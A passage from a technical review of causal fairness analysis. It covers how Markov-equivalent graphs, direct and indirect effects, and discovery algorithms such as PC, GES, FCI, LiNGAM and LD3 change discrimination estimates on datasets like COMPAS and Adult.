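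| Most accurate | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Most accurate with no effect if religion affects district | 0.58, 0.18 | 0.82, 0.42 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.224 |
| Most accurate with no effect in either case | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

If the lender knew that religion affects district, it could keep the whole difference between north and south and offset the effect of religion by moving each faith's scores by 0.12. But if district affects religion, the same correction creates an opposite effect of the same size. A lender that doesn't know which affects which, and wants religion to have no effect in either case, has to give everyone the same score. In this example, not knowing the edge's direction reduces accuracy more than removing the effect of religion would if either direction were known.

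Suppose the lender tolerates an effect of up to 0.05. If the limit applies to the average size of the effect over the two cases, the most accurate model scores northerners 0.583 and southerners 0.417. Its effect is 0.10, twice the limit, if religion affects district, and zero otherwise. If the limit applies to the worst case, the most accurate model also subtracts 0.025 from the majority's scores and adds 0.025 to the minority's. The effect is then 0.05 if religion affects district and −0.05 otherwise. The mean squared error rises from 0.224 to 0.228.

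The worst-case limit suits a lender that has to guarantee that the limit holds in the true graph, whichever graph that is. An average limit is harder to justify because it treats all the orientations as equally likely, which the data give no reason to assume.

### Candidate parents in a graph of clusters

Chikahara builds his cluster method on the approach of Li and colleagues. An algorithm called CLOC learns the cluster graph from data, and the method then lists the possible parent clusters of the sensitive cluster. A set of neighbouring clusters qualifies if it meets two conditions:

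- For every pair in the set, either an edge joins the two clusters or the independence tests allow both to point into the sensitive cluster. The tests allow this if the two clusters are independent given some set of other clusters and remain independent when the sensitive cluster is added to that set.
- No directed path runs from a neighbour outside the set to one inside it, because this would create a loop.

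Adjusting for all the parents is always enough in a graph of single variables, but it can fail in a graph of clusters because paths inside a cluster can connect variables that the cluster graph seems to separate. The tests mark the clusters where this might happen, and the method adds more clusters to the adjustment set. If it cannot confirm that the enlarged set works, it splits the marked clusters into single variables and learns the graph again, which at worst produces an ordinary CPDAG.

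The penalty is the largest discrepancy over all the adjustment sets. To save time when A has many values, Chikahara compares the predictions for each value with the average over all values, instead of comparing every pair. Training uses a smooth approximation to the maximum.

### Most of the unfairness came from errors in the graph

Chikahara tested the three penalty methods on simulated data with 15, 30 or 45 variables in clusters of three, using 20 datasets of 5,000 records for each size. The table shows unfairness, measured by MMD, for linear relationships. The first number in each cell is for the correct CPDAG, or the correct cluster version of it, and the second is for a graph learned from the data.

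| Method | 15 variables | 30 variables | 45 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.012 → 0.069 | 0.014 → 0.071 | 0.018 → 0.040 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.019 → 0.069 | 0.018 → 0.072 | 0.010 → 0.052 |
| Chikahara | 0.021 → 0.060 | 0.014 → 0.056 | 0.013 → 0.020 |

With the correct graph, all three methods work well and clustering has no clear advantage. With learned graphs, the methods of Zuo et al. and Li et al. are about as unfair as a model that drops A, which scored 0.071, 0.062 and 0.046. This casts doubt on whether the method of Zuo et al. is robust to causal discovery. They concluded that it is because its trade-off curves looked similar for graphs with 10 and 20 variables.

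The cluster method does best with learned graphs, most clearly with 45 variables. But the results vary a lot between datasets. Its score of 0.060 with 15 variables, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.054.

The worst-case penalty did not always lead to larger errors. With the correct graph and 15 variables, the RMSE was 0.596 for the cluster method, 0.655 for the method of Zuo and colleagues, and 0.869 for the method of Li and colleagues. Chikahara describes the last method as penalising the largest effect over people with different features, which is stricter than limiting the average effect. He also used the default penalty strength λ for that method but tuned λ for his own on validation data, which may partly explain the difference in error.

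Results on denser graphs are better evidence for covering every parent set. When Chikahara doubled the average number of edges per variable, the method of Zuo and colleagues had an unfairness of 0.302 with 45 variables and a learned graph, compared with 0.061 for a model with no fairness penalty. Even with the correct CPDAG, the method scored 0.108, while the two worst-case methods both scored 0.012. Chikahara attributes the failure to undirected edges at A, which violate the method's condition for identifying the effect. Penalizing the wrong effect can therefore make a model less fair than it would be with no penalty.

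The average number of adjustment sets fell as the graphs became denser, so density alone did not make the worst case harder to cover. The number of sets depends on how many undirected edges there are at A, and splitting clusters often oriented some of them. A few dense graphs still had as many as 64 sets, and a model has to satisfy the penalty for all of them at once.

### Real data and a badly chosen partition

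Chikahara also used three real datasets. The sensitive attributes were gender and race in the Adult census records, gender and age in the German credit data on 1,000 people, and disability in the records of 32,593 Open University students. Each cell gives AUROC, then unfairness.

| Model | Adult | German credit | Open University |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, no penalty | 0.874, 0.030 | 0.762, 0.173 | 0.697, 0.061 |
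| All inputs except A | 0.805, 0.018 | 0.695, 0.101 | 0.654, 0.004 |
| Non-descendants of A only | 0.709, 0 | 0.582, 0 | 0.628, 0 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.812, 0.015 | 0.756, 0.082 | 0.641, 0.005 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.764, 0.015 | 0.750, 0.151 | 0.639, 0.003 |
| Chikahara | 0.829, 0.014 | 0.760, 0.065 | 0.660, 0.001 |

The cluster method has the best average scores among the three penalty methods on every dataset, though its fairness advantage on Adult is negligible. The table also shows how much accuracy a model loses when it uses only non-descendants. On the German data, that model is not much better than chance.

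Clustering probably contributed little to these gains. The Open University graph had no clusters of more than one variable, the German graph had one pair (credit amount and duration), and the Adult graph had two pairs. The gains are more likely due to differences in the algorithms that learned the graphs and in the form and strength of the penalty. The unfairness scores also depend on unconfirmed causal graphs from earlier studies.

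Users of the cluster method choose the clusters, and the theory requires that the arrows between clusters form no loops. A user could easily break this rule by accident. For example, if age affects income and education affects job, grouping age with job and education with income creates arrows in both directions between the two clusters.

Chikahara forced such loops into the simulated data and repeated the linear experiment. With 15, 30 and 45 variables, the cluster method's unfairness was 0.072, 0.041 and 0.027, compared with 0.071, 0.034 and 0.035 for a model that only dropped A. So with a bad partition, the method was no fairer than dropping A at 15 and 30 variables, although its predictions were more accurate at all three sizes. With 30 variables, for example, its RMSE was 0.622, compared with 0.753 for the model that dropped A.

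## Direct and indirect discrimination when the order of intermediate variables is unknown

Under the root assumption, the total effect of A on a score is the difference between the groups' average scores. A court or an employer may also need to know how that effect divides among the causal routes from A to the score. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, relate these routes to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment forbids using the protected attribute itself, which corresponds to a direct effect. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that harm a group, although the law may allow them if they are necessary to the business. An analyst therefore has to separate the effect through job-related variables from the rest, and the result can depend on which intermediate variable comes first.

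### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

A mediator is a variable that A affects and that in turn affects the outcome. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model of college admissions, the mediator is the choice of department, and half of women and 70% of men apply to science. Suppose that everyone has a 10% chance of admission except men who apply to science, who have an 80% chance. The admission rate is then 10% for women and 59% for men, so the total effect of being male is 0.49. There are several ways to isolate part of it, where $a_0$ is the baseline value of A (here, female) and $a_1$ is the other value:

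- The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at the same value m for everyone and changes A. It equals $E[Y \mid do(a_1, m)] - E[Y \mid do(a_0, m)]$, which is 0.7 if everyone applies to science and 0 if nobody does.
- The natural direct effect changes A but leaves each person's mediator at the value it would have had under $a_0$. It equals $E[Y_{a_1, M_{a_0}}] - E[Y_{a_0}]$. If the college treated women as men but they chose departments as women do, half would have an 80% chance, so the effect is 0.35.
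- The natural indirect effect changes only the mediator, to the value it would have had under $a_1$. It equals $E[Y_{a_0, M_{a_1}}] - E[Y_{a_0}]$, which is 0 here because the choice of department makes no difference to a woman's chances.

The two natural effects don't add up to the total effect of 0.49, because department affects admission only for men. To get the total, one has to measure the indirect effect for men instead of women. If men chose departments as women do, their admission rate would fall from 59% to 45%, a difference of 0.14. Adding this to the direct effect of 0.35 gives 0.49.

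A path-specific effect extends this idea to several mediators by letting A take its new value along chosen paths and keep its old value along the others. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain why adjusting for confounders is not enough to estimate such effects. The size of the effect also depends on whether the people whose mediator responds most to A are the same people whose outcome responds most to the mediator. Analysts therefore need a model that rules out certain dependencies of this kind.

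### Two ways to divide the same gap

Suppose the construction company for which strength is an admissible variable ranks applicants by their experience on building sites. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, M1 is strength and M2 is site experience, both on standardised scales. These equations fit its records, where N1 and N2 are independent Gaussian noise terms with variance 1:

$$M_1 = A + N_1, \qquad M_2 = 0.2A + 0.5M_1 + N_2$$

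Here stronger people find more site work. But site work also builds strength, and equations with the arrow reversed fit equally well:

$$M_2 = 0.7A + N_2', \qquad M_1 = 0.72A + 0.4M_2 + N_1'$$

The new noise terms are also independent and Gaussian, with variances of 1.25 for $N_2'$ and 0.8 for $N_1'$. For each gender, both pairs of equations give the same means, variances and covariance, and so the same distribution.

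In both graphs, gender (A) has no causes and men score 0.7 higher on average. The graphs differ in how much of that gap remains when an intervention holds strength (M1) fixed. If strength affects experience (M2), 0.2 remains, because the other 0.5 runs through strength. If experience affects strength, fixing strength does not change experience, so the whole 0.7 remains. The 0.2 is the coefficient of A in a regression of M2 on A and M1, and the 0.7 is its coefficient in a regression of M2 on A alone. The identification condition for joint interventions fails because an undirected edge joins M1, which is admissible, to M2, which is neither admissible nor sensitive.

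The company can still conclude that gender affects the ranking by some route other than strength. As shown earlier, the graphs in a class that satisfy the root assumption either all have unresolved discrimination or all lack it. The amount can differ between these graphs, however, and the company needs to know the amount if it wants to correct the score.

The table shows the effect of gender on several corrected scores, with strength held fixed.

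| Score | If strength affects experience | If experience affects strength |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| M2 − 0.2A | 0 | 0.5 |
| M2 − 0.45A | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| M2 − 0.7A | −0.5 | 0 |
| M1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.2A is correct in the first graph but leaves most of the unfair effect in the second. Subtracting 0.7A is correct in the second graph, but in the first it also removes the 0.5 that men gain through strength, which the company had decided to allow. Subtracting 0.45A limits the error to 0.25 but is wrong in both graphs, removing too much in the first and too little in the second. Cutting edges has the same problem. The edge to cut is A → M2 in both graphs, but the resulting synthetic data would leave men 0.5 ahead of women in experience in the first graph and level with them in the second.

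No linear score that gives any weight to experience has a zero effect in both graphs. For a score $cA + bM_1 + dM_2$, the effect is $c + 0.2d$ in one graph and $c + 0.7d$ in the other, and both are zero only if $c$ and $d$ are zero. That leaves ranking by strength alone, but strength accounts for only a fifth of the variation in experience among people of the same gender. Ranking by strength also widens the gap between men and women from 0.63 to 1 within-gender standard deviations, although the wider gap is fair by the company's own standard.

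If the company scored applicants on both experience and strength, the direction of the edge between them would also affect which quantities it could estimate. If experience affects strength, then experience is a common cause of strength and the score, and gender affects experience. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* that the usual conditions for natural direct effects forbid such a variable, while those for controlled direct effects allow it.

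### Listing every possible division

IDA lists the possible total effects of A by going through A's possible parent sets. *Local Causal Network Learning for Finding Pairs of Total and Direct Effects* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to pairs of total and direct effects. With linear equations and Gaussian noise, the direct effect comes from a second regression, which includes the outcome's other parents instead of A's parents. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

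The method can't list the two kinds of parent set separately and then combine them freely. In an undirected triangle joining A, W and Y, W could be A's only parent, and A could be Y's only parent, but together these would form the loop W → A → Y → W. Liu and colleagues prove that, when an undirected edge joins A and Y, checking the subgraph of their neighbours is enough to exclude such combinations. Their method learns only the part of the graph around A and sometimes around the outcome.

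They illustrate it on a modified version of a standard 37-variable test network. For one treatment and outcome, the class allows four pairs of total and direct effects: (0.75, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Only in the first two does nothing cause the treatment. The root assumption would therefore settle the total effect at 0.75 but, as with the company's records, leave the direct effect undetermined, at either 0.5 or 0.75.

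*Inference for Individual Mediation Effects and Interventional Effects* (2018) also computes the possible effects through a mediator from an estimated CPDAG, but then averages them. For the construction company, the effect through strength is 0.5 or 0, and using the average of 0.25 would lead to the correction that subtracts 0.45A.

### Finding only the direct causes of the decision

Determining whether A directly affects a decision Y, with all the mediators held fixed, does not require knowing the mediators' order. If Y comes after every other variable, its Markov boundary consists of its parents. This boundary is the same in every graph of the class, so Y's parents can be identified from data even if many other edges remain undirected.

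Maasch and colleagues use this in an algorithm called LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination). It takes A, Y and a list of other variables, and proceeds in five steps:

1. Discard any variable that is independent of both A and Y, and any that is related to Y but becomes independent of it given A.
2. Set aside any variable that is independent of A but becomes dependent on A given Y. Such variables are related to Y by routes that don't involve A.
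3. Test each remaining variable for dependence on Y, given A, the variables set aside and all the other remaining variables. Those that are still dependent are parents of Y.
4. Test each variable set aside in the same way, given A, the parents from step 3 and the others set aside.
5. Test whether A and Y are independent given the parents from step 3. If they are not, A is itself a parent of Y.

This takes at most five tests per variable plus one at the end, whereas the number of tests in PC can grow exponentially. But step 3 conditions on many variables at once, so a small sample leaves few observations for each combination of their values.

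LD3 also returns Y's other parents as an adjustment set for a weighted controlled direct effect, which averages the controlled direct effect over the mediator's distribution in the whole population. In the admissions example, with equal numbers of men and women, 60% of applicants choose science, so the weighted effect is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A nonzero value indicates direct discrimination, but a value of zero does not rule it out, because a penalty at one value of the mediator can cancel an advantage at another.

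Besides faithfulness and the absence of loops, the guarantees need two main assumptions: Y has no effects among the recorded variables, and the records include every parent of Y. Hidden variables elsewhere do not invalidate the guarantees. Under these assumptions, adjusting for every recorded variable would also give an unbiased estimate, so an analyst could skip discovery. LD3's advantage is a shorter list, which is easier to interpret and makes the estimate more precise. In one linear simulation, adjusting for everything made the variance of the estimate 7.8 to 9.6 times as large.

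The assumption about parents matters more. In a simulation with a true direct effect of 1.25, hiding one confounder raised the estimate to 1.70, while hiding a confounder that was not a parent of Y left it at 1.25. Because the simulation had a real direct effect, it does not show how often a missing variable makes LD3 report discrimination where there is none.

### Race, risk scores and liver transplants

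Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to the COMPAS records of 6,150 black and white defendants, using three significance levels for the tests. LD3 found a direct effect of race on the COMPAS risk score at every level, as did PC and LDECC, another local algorithm. The developer's guide mentions juvenile delinquency as an input to the score. LD3 found this input at every level, and the other two algorithms never did.

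When the outcome was actual reoffending within two years, LD3's estimate of the direct effect of race was never statistically significant. With PC and LDECC, the estimate was highly significant in some settings and far from significant in others. LD3's results were therefore more stable, and the other algorithms took 46 times as long on average.

The direct effect on the risk score is still weak evidence that the scoring formula uses race. The score has other inputs besides criminal history and juvenile delinquency. If one of them is missing from the records and associated with race, its influence can appear in LD3's output as an arrow from race to the score. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this with these data alone.

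They also studied whether sex affects who receives a liver transplant in the United States, using data on 21,101 adult patients from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022. LD3 found a direct effect of sex in both periods. Its lists of parents included known criteria of the allocation policy, such as initial liver disease severity score, age and region, but also ethnicity, education and payment method. PC and LDECC agreed with LD3 about sex, but most of their lists left out known criteria. PC also produced arrows from weight and height to sex, and LDECC reported impossible effects of the outcome. These errors make the agreement on sex less reassuring. All three results could also reflect an unrecorded cause of allocation that differs between men and women.

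LD3 can find variables that lie between A and the decision, but it does not distinguish mediators from confounders, so it cannot determine how much of a gap is indirect discrimination and how much comes from common causes.

### Treating the mediators as one block

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model makes that distinction without a full graph. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups: the sensitive attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators W, and the confounders Z, which A does not affect. The model says nothing about the arrows within W or within Z. Their Theorem 9 states that these arrows make no difference to the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects, either for the whole population or for groups defined by A or Z. The formula for the natural direct effect shows why:

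$$\sum_{z,w} \big(P(y \mid a_1, z, w) - P(y \mid a_0, z, w)\big)\,P(w \mid a_0, z)\,P(z)$$

The direct and indirect effects depend on the mediators only through their joint distribution, which is the same whichever mediator comes first. For the construction company, W contains strength and experience, and the score comes after both. In both graphs, the direct effect of gender on the ranking is 0 and the indirect effect is 0.7.

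Plečko and Bareinboim call the model an equivalence class of causal diagrams, as does *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), which applies the model in an auditing tool. Unlike the members of a Markov equivalence class, the diagrams in this class can differ in which edges exist within a block as well as in the edges' directions, and they need not imply the same independences. The analyst defines the class by sorting the variables, so no discovery algorithm is required.

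Sorting them can be the hard part. The bank doesn't know whether marital status affects income, so it can't tell whether income belongs in W or Z. The root assumption removes this difficulty, because A then has no possible descendants.

The outcome must also come after the whole block. Suppose an auditor asks whether building firms discriminate when they assign site work. Experience is then the outcome and strength the only mediator, and the model gives a direct effect of 0.2. But if site work builds strength, strength is an effect of the outcome, and the correct direct effect is 0.7.

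An analyst can use the blocks to decide which kinds of influence to remove. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), for example, calls a predictor fair if the effect along every forbidden pathway is zero. But the blocks don't provide enough detail for a rule that treats some mediators differently from others. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with COMPAS, where non-white defendants are 9 percentage points more likely to be classified as high-risk. They find an indirect effect of 5.7 points through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge, and a spurious effect of 4.0 points through age and gender.

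Plečko and Bareinboim then imagine a judge who allows the use of prior offences and the charge but not juvenile offences. The 5.7 points combine permitted and forbidden influences, so they turn to a more detailed causal diagram to separate the two. Dates could supply part of that diagram, since juvenile offences come before adult ones. Dates would not help the construction company if its applicants gained strength and site experience over the same years.

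## How discovery algorithms change fairness conclusions on real data

In practice, analysts have to estimate the equivalence class from records, and different discovery algorithms often return different graphs from the same records. These graphs can disagree about how large the discrimination is and even about which group it harms. There are three possible causes:

- **Equivalence.** The graphs belong to the same class and differ only in edges that the data leave undirected. More observational data cannot resolve the conflict.
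- **Sampling error.** A finite sample led an algorithm to miss an edge, add a false one or misplace a collider. More data should reduce such errors.
- **A violated assumption.** For example, two variables have a hidden common cause, or a test assumes linear relationships when the real ones are curved. More data may then only make an algorithm more certain of a wrong graph.

Equivalence is easy to check by comparing two graphs' skeletons and unshielded colliders. If either differs, the graphs are not equivalent and at least one is wrong. It is harder to tell sampling error from a violated assumption, since both produce wrong edges.

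### Five algorithms on a known graph

*Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) compared five algorithms. PC and GES return a CPDAG. FCI extends PC to allow for hidden common causes and marks edges where one may be present. LiNGAM assumes linear equations with non-Gaussian noise and returns a single DAG. SBCN, designed to measure discrimination, gives each value of a variable, such as "female", its own node. It draws an arrow from one value to another if the first comes earlier and raises the probability of the second, so an arrow does not necessarily mean that intervening on the first would affect the second.

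The first test used 100,000 simulated records of six variables, with seven arrows between them and Gaussian noise. PC, FCI and GES all found the correct skeleton and directed four of the seven edges correctly. The other three edges form a chain, X4 – X2 – X1 – X3, which can be directed in four ways without creating a new collider, so the four resulting DAGs are Markov equivalent. Knowing that X1 comes before X2 would also orient X2 → X4 and leave two DAGs.

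LiNGAM returned a wrong graph from the same records because it assumes non-Gaussian noise and their noise was Gaussian. When Binkytė and colleagues repeated the test with uniform noise, LiNGAM recovered every arrow. Even then, lowering the cutoff for discarding weak links from 0.05 to 0.03 added a false edge.

### COMPAS: reversing one edge changes the sign

Binkytė and colleagues then applied the algorithms, except LiNGAM, to the COMPAS and Adult records. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, covered more datasets. The authors sorted variables into tiers by time and ruled out arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. When a graph still had undirected edges, they calculated each measure for every valid orientation.

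The COMPAS analysis used race, sex, age, prior offences and violent reoffending within two years, with race, sex and age together in the first tier. It counted an effect of race through age or sex as indirect discrimination, and an effect along any path through prior offences as explained. Positive numbers mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants.

The PC algorithm left two edges undirected, race – age and race – sex. Three of the four possible orientations are valid, because the fourth, with both edges pointing at race, would create a new collider.

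| Orientation of PC's graph | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|
| race → age and race → sex | 0.096 |
| race → age and sex → race | −0.018 |
| age → race and race → sex | −0.064 |

Reversing the edge between race and age changes the conclusion from indirect discrimination against non-white defendants to indirect discrimination in their favour. The conflict arises from Markov equivalence, since all three graphs belong to the class that the PC algorithm returned.

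The sizes of these effects are less certain. In a linear model, the effect through age and sex together would be the sum of the effects through each, but −0.018 and −0.064 do not add up to 0.096. Interactions between the variables or unstable estimates might explain the difference. The reported ranges reflect only the different orientations, not sampling error. An arrow between race and age is also implausible in either direction. The two are more likely to be associated because of who ends up in police records, and such selection would violate an assumption behind all three graphs.

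The estimated direct effect of race also varies within PC's class, from −0.012 to 0.067. The formula for the natural direct effect depends on whether a third variable is a mediator or a confounder, although Binkytė and colleagues state that it does not. It weights the variable's values by their frequency in the baseline group if the variable is a mediator, and in the whole population if it is a confounder. In the earlier admissions example, the direct effect of being male was 0.35 with department as a mediator. With equal numbers of men and women, the same records would give 0.42 if department were a confounder. So an edge between A and the decision appears in either all graphs in a class or none, but the size of the natural direct effect can differ between them.

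Other conflicts on COMPAS are not due to equivalence:

- **Total effect.** The estimate is 0.125, the raw gap, if no arrow enters race, which PC and GES both allow. With FCI's graph it is only 0.050, because arrows run from both age and sex into race. PC's class excludes that combination, so PC and FCI disagree about which independences hold in the data.
- **Direct edge.** PC and FCI found an edge between race and reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. Binkytė and colleagues point to the threshold for accepting a causal relation. A weak association near that threshold would also fit the mixed results for this effect in the LD3 study.

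The paper does not show whether sampling error or a violated assumption caused these two conflicts. Repeating the analysis on random subsamples could show how stable the edges are, but it would not reveal a hidden common cause.

### Adult: the same effect under a different label

For the Adult census records, Binkytė and colleagues used sex as the sensitive attribute and income as the outcome. They counted effects through age or marital status as indirect discrimination and effects through education as explained. PC, FCI and GES all left the edge between sex and age undirected.

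Age was the only other variable in the first tier, so only age can be a parent of sex. By the parent adjustment formula, the total effect is therefore either 0.196, if sex has no parents, or 0.157, if age is its parent. Binkytė and colleagues report these values for GES, and they should be the same for any graph with an edge between age and sex.

Indirect discrimination changes much more. In the graph that PC and FCI returned, it is 0.184 with sex → age but −0.003 with age → sex. The authors explain that sex → age opens another path to income, through age. But reversing the edge changes the total effect by only 0.039, so most of the 0.187 change must come from effects being counted in a different category. The explained part is highest, at 0.132, when age affects sex. An auditor could therefore report either substantial indirect discrimination or a gap that education mostly explains, depending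 on the direction of an edge that the data cannot orient.

With GES, the explained part is either zero or slightly negative (−0.027), whereas with PC and FCI it is always positive. The GES graph has no edge between sex and education, while the other two graphs do, so the difference is not due to Markov equivalence.

Zanna and colleagues also ran PC, FCI and GES on Adult, but included more columns, among them race, occupation and relationship. PC and GES both found a direct arrow from sex to income, whereas Binkytė and colleagues found none with either algorithm. The extra columns should not add this arrow. If sex and income are independent given some of the original columns, adding other columns to the dataset doesn't change that. More likely explanations are differences in how the two teams coded the data, which tests and scores they used, or how the algorithms searched.

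FCI found only one fully directed path to income from the four attributes that Zanna and colleagues examined, and that path began at marital status. This is partly because FCI allows for hidden common causes, which leaves more edge directions undetermined. GES found no directed path from race to income. Zanna and colleagues distinguish an absent path like this one from the unresolved paths in the FCI graph.

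### When the skeleton is wrong

Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues also analysed German credit data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. GES found no path from sex to default, so every measure of discrimination was zero. PC found several possible paths and gave a total effect of 0.021 if age affects sex and 0.074 if sex affects age. PC's estimates differ because Markov equivalent graphs can orient the edge between age and sex either way. PC and GES also disagree about the skeleton, that is, which variables are directly connected. With only 1,000 records, sampling error is a likely cause of that disagreement.

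In their Dutch census results, PC and FCI left the edge between employment and marital status undirected. The authors note that either direction would create a new collider, so the graph does not represent any DAG. With 60,420 records, a violated assumption seems a more likely cause than sampling error, though the authors did not test this.

Errors in the skeleton can be much more common than errors in direction. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared graphs learned from heart failure data with a benchmark of 27 edges, ignoring direction. PC and FCI each found 7 of the edges, GES found 6 and a version of LiNGAM found 10. If the benchmark is right, each learned graph is missing most of the true edges, so listing every orientation of these graphs would cover only a small part of the uncertainty.

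### Using what is already known about time

Fairness analysts usually know something about the order of the variables before they start. In *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (2024), Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt use this knowledge to learn better graphs and then sort sensitive attributes into four classes. A is the sensitive attribute, Y is the target, and X and M are other variables.

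| Class | Typical structure | Suggested response if the influence is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic | A → Y, A → X → Y, or both with effects in the same direction | Remove A and reduce its influence on X |
| Unproblematic | No path of any kind between A and Y | None needed, though removing A is safest |
| Blocked | A → X ← M → Y | Remove both A and X, or keep both |
| Opposing effects | A → Y and A → X → Y, with effects in opposite directions | Remove both A and X, or keep both |

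Their example of a blocked attribute is gender in a model that predicts whether students pass a course. Motivation (M) affects the result in this course (Y) and in an earlier one (X), where the professor discriminated by gender. Gender has no effect on Y, but a model that uses X without gender underestimates the motivation of the students who were discriminated against. A model that uses both can correct for this, as the insurer's regression on car colour and race did.

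If the records don't include motivation, the same situation can look like gender has opposing effects on Y. Gender and Y are still independent overall, but become dependent given X. An algorithm constrained to place Y last has to draw X → Y, and then add an arrow from gender to Y that cancels the path through X. PC would delete the edge between gender and Y and draw an impossible arrow from Y to X. The graphs conflict because a hidden common cause violates an assumption, so more records would not resolve the conflict.

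Cohausz and colleagues put sensitive attributes in the first tier, ordinary predictors in the second and the target in the last. No arrow may run from a later tier to an earlier one. They added this rule to three algorithms. Hill climbing, a score-based method that changes a DAG step by step, and their version of LiNGAM both exclude forbidden arrows from the start. PC uses the tiers only at the end, to direct edges that are still undirected, so an earlier error can leave a forbidden arrow in place.

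They tested the algorithms on data from eight known networks, with 500, 1,000 or 10,000 records, and repeated each setting 30 times. The table shows the average number of edges divided by the number in the true graph, without and with the tiers.

| Algorithm | Correct edges | Wrong edges |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.33 → 0.22 |
| Hill climbing | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| LiNGAM | 0.52 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.68 |

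The tiers reduced wrong edges for every algorithm. With the tiers, hill climbing found the most correct edges and the fewest wrong ones, but its results are not directly comparable with PC's because the authors judged PC against the true CPDAG and the other two algorithms against the true DAG. Reversing an edge that the data cannot orient counts as an error against a DAG, so some of the improvement probably comes from the tiers fixing directions that hill climbing had previously chosen arbitrarily.

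Without tiers, the average number of wrong edges rose from 0.54 with 500 records to 0.59 with 10,000. With tiers, it rose from 0.33 to 0.41. Sampling error should fall as the number of records grows, so violated assumptions are a plausible cause. Five of the networks produce discrete data, which do not suit LiNGAM, and two others contain nonlinear relationships.

The improvement in fairness assessments was smaller. Cohausz and colleagues checked how often each learned graph put a sensitive attribute in the right class, and the tiers helped only a little. With tiers, hill climbing correctly identified more than 75% of problematic attributes, about 67% of blocked ones and about 35% of those with opposing effects. The algorithms often labelled attributes in the last group as problematic, which would at least prompt an analyst to look more closely.

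In a later journal article, *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025) likewise report that background knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate and that this helps fairness assessments. They also call for involving the people affected by a system.

Better average accuracy may not help a discovery method find the edge that a fairness conclusion depends on. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) used language models to propose causal graphs. In its case study, sex affected a cognitive test score through brain volume. The method found the edge from brain volume to the score in every run, but the edge from sex to brain volume appeared in only one of 15 candidate graphs and in none of the final ones. The missing edge was one of 19 counted in the accuracy score, but its absence removed the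 entire effect of sex from the fairness analysis.

### Why a single graph is an arbitrary choice

Hill climbing returns a fully directed graph even when the data support only a CPDAG. Suppose the lender runs it on the records of religion, district and approval, using the Bayesian information criterion as the score. The program starts with no edges and first adds the one that improves the score most, which is the edge between religion and district because they have the strongest association. Both directions improve the score equally, so the program has to choose between them by some other rule, such as the order of the columns.

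If the algorithm picks religion → district, the best next step is to add district → approval, which completes the chain. The lender then estimates that religion has an effect of 0.24 on approval. If the algorithm picks district → religion, the next step leads to the fork or the reversed chain, and the estimated effect is zero. So the order of columns in a spreadsheet could determine whether the lender finds discrimination.

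Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, present a general result about rules that choose edge directions from data. They define three properties:

- A rule is complete if it directs every edge.
- It is stable if it gives the same answer for every dataset drawn from the same source.
- It is faithful if it always agrees with the directions that the dataset at hand favours. (This is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery.)

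They conclude that no rule can have all three properties if the equivalence class contains more than one DAG. A rule that is complete and stable always returns the same DAG. If another dataset from the same source happens to favour a different DAG, the rule still returns the first one, so it is not faithful.

The argument depends on different datasets favouring different members of the class. This can happen with LiNGAM when the noise is Gaussian, because chance patterns in the sample then determine the edge directions. It does not happen with the Bayesian information criterion, which gives every member of a class the same score. Caraker and colleagues also attach unreliable error rates to the theorem. They count two DAGs in the class X – Y – Z, which has three, and assume that datasets favour each member equally often.

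The chain, the fork and the reversed chain can all generate the lender's datasets with the same probabilities. A rule that uses only the data therefore returns a given graph just as often whichever graph is true. If it returns the chain 60% of the time, the fork 30% and the reversed chain 10%, it is right 60% of the time if the chain is true but only 10% if the reversed chain is true. The three percentages cannot add up to more than 100, so for at least one of the three graphs, the rule is right at most a third of the time when that graph is true. With n DAGs in the class, the limit is 1/n.

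Uehara (2026), in *Iterative Causal Discovery*, objects that algorithms returning a directed graph do not show which directions the data identified. PC and GES avoid this problem by leaving some edges undirected. Uehara proposes attaching a code to each edge that gives either the theorem justifying its direction or the reason the direction is unknown, along with a question for an expert who might settle it.

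An analyst with a single DAG can recover its equivalence class by removing every arrowhead outside the unshielded colliders and then applying Meek's first three rules. This is the right correction for hill climbing, but applied to LiNGAM's output, it would discard directions that are justified if the equations are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian.

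## Auditing models and advising individuals across all remaining graphs

An auditor who has an equivalence class instead of a single graph can compute a fairness measure for every graph in the class. The auditor can then report the range of values, a weighted average, or the worst value. The table shows these options for three earlier examples, with equal weights in the average.

| Measure | Value in each graph | Average | Worst case |
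|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of religion on loan approval | 0.24, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Men's lead in site experience, with strength held fixed | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
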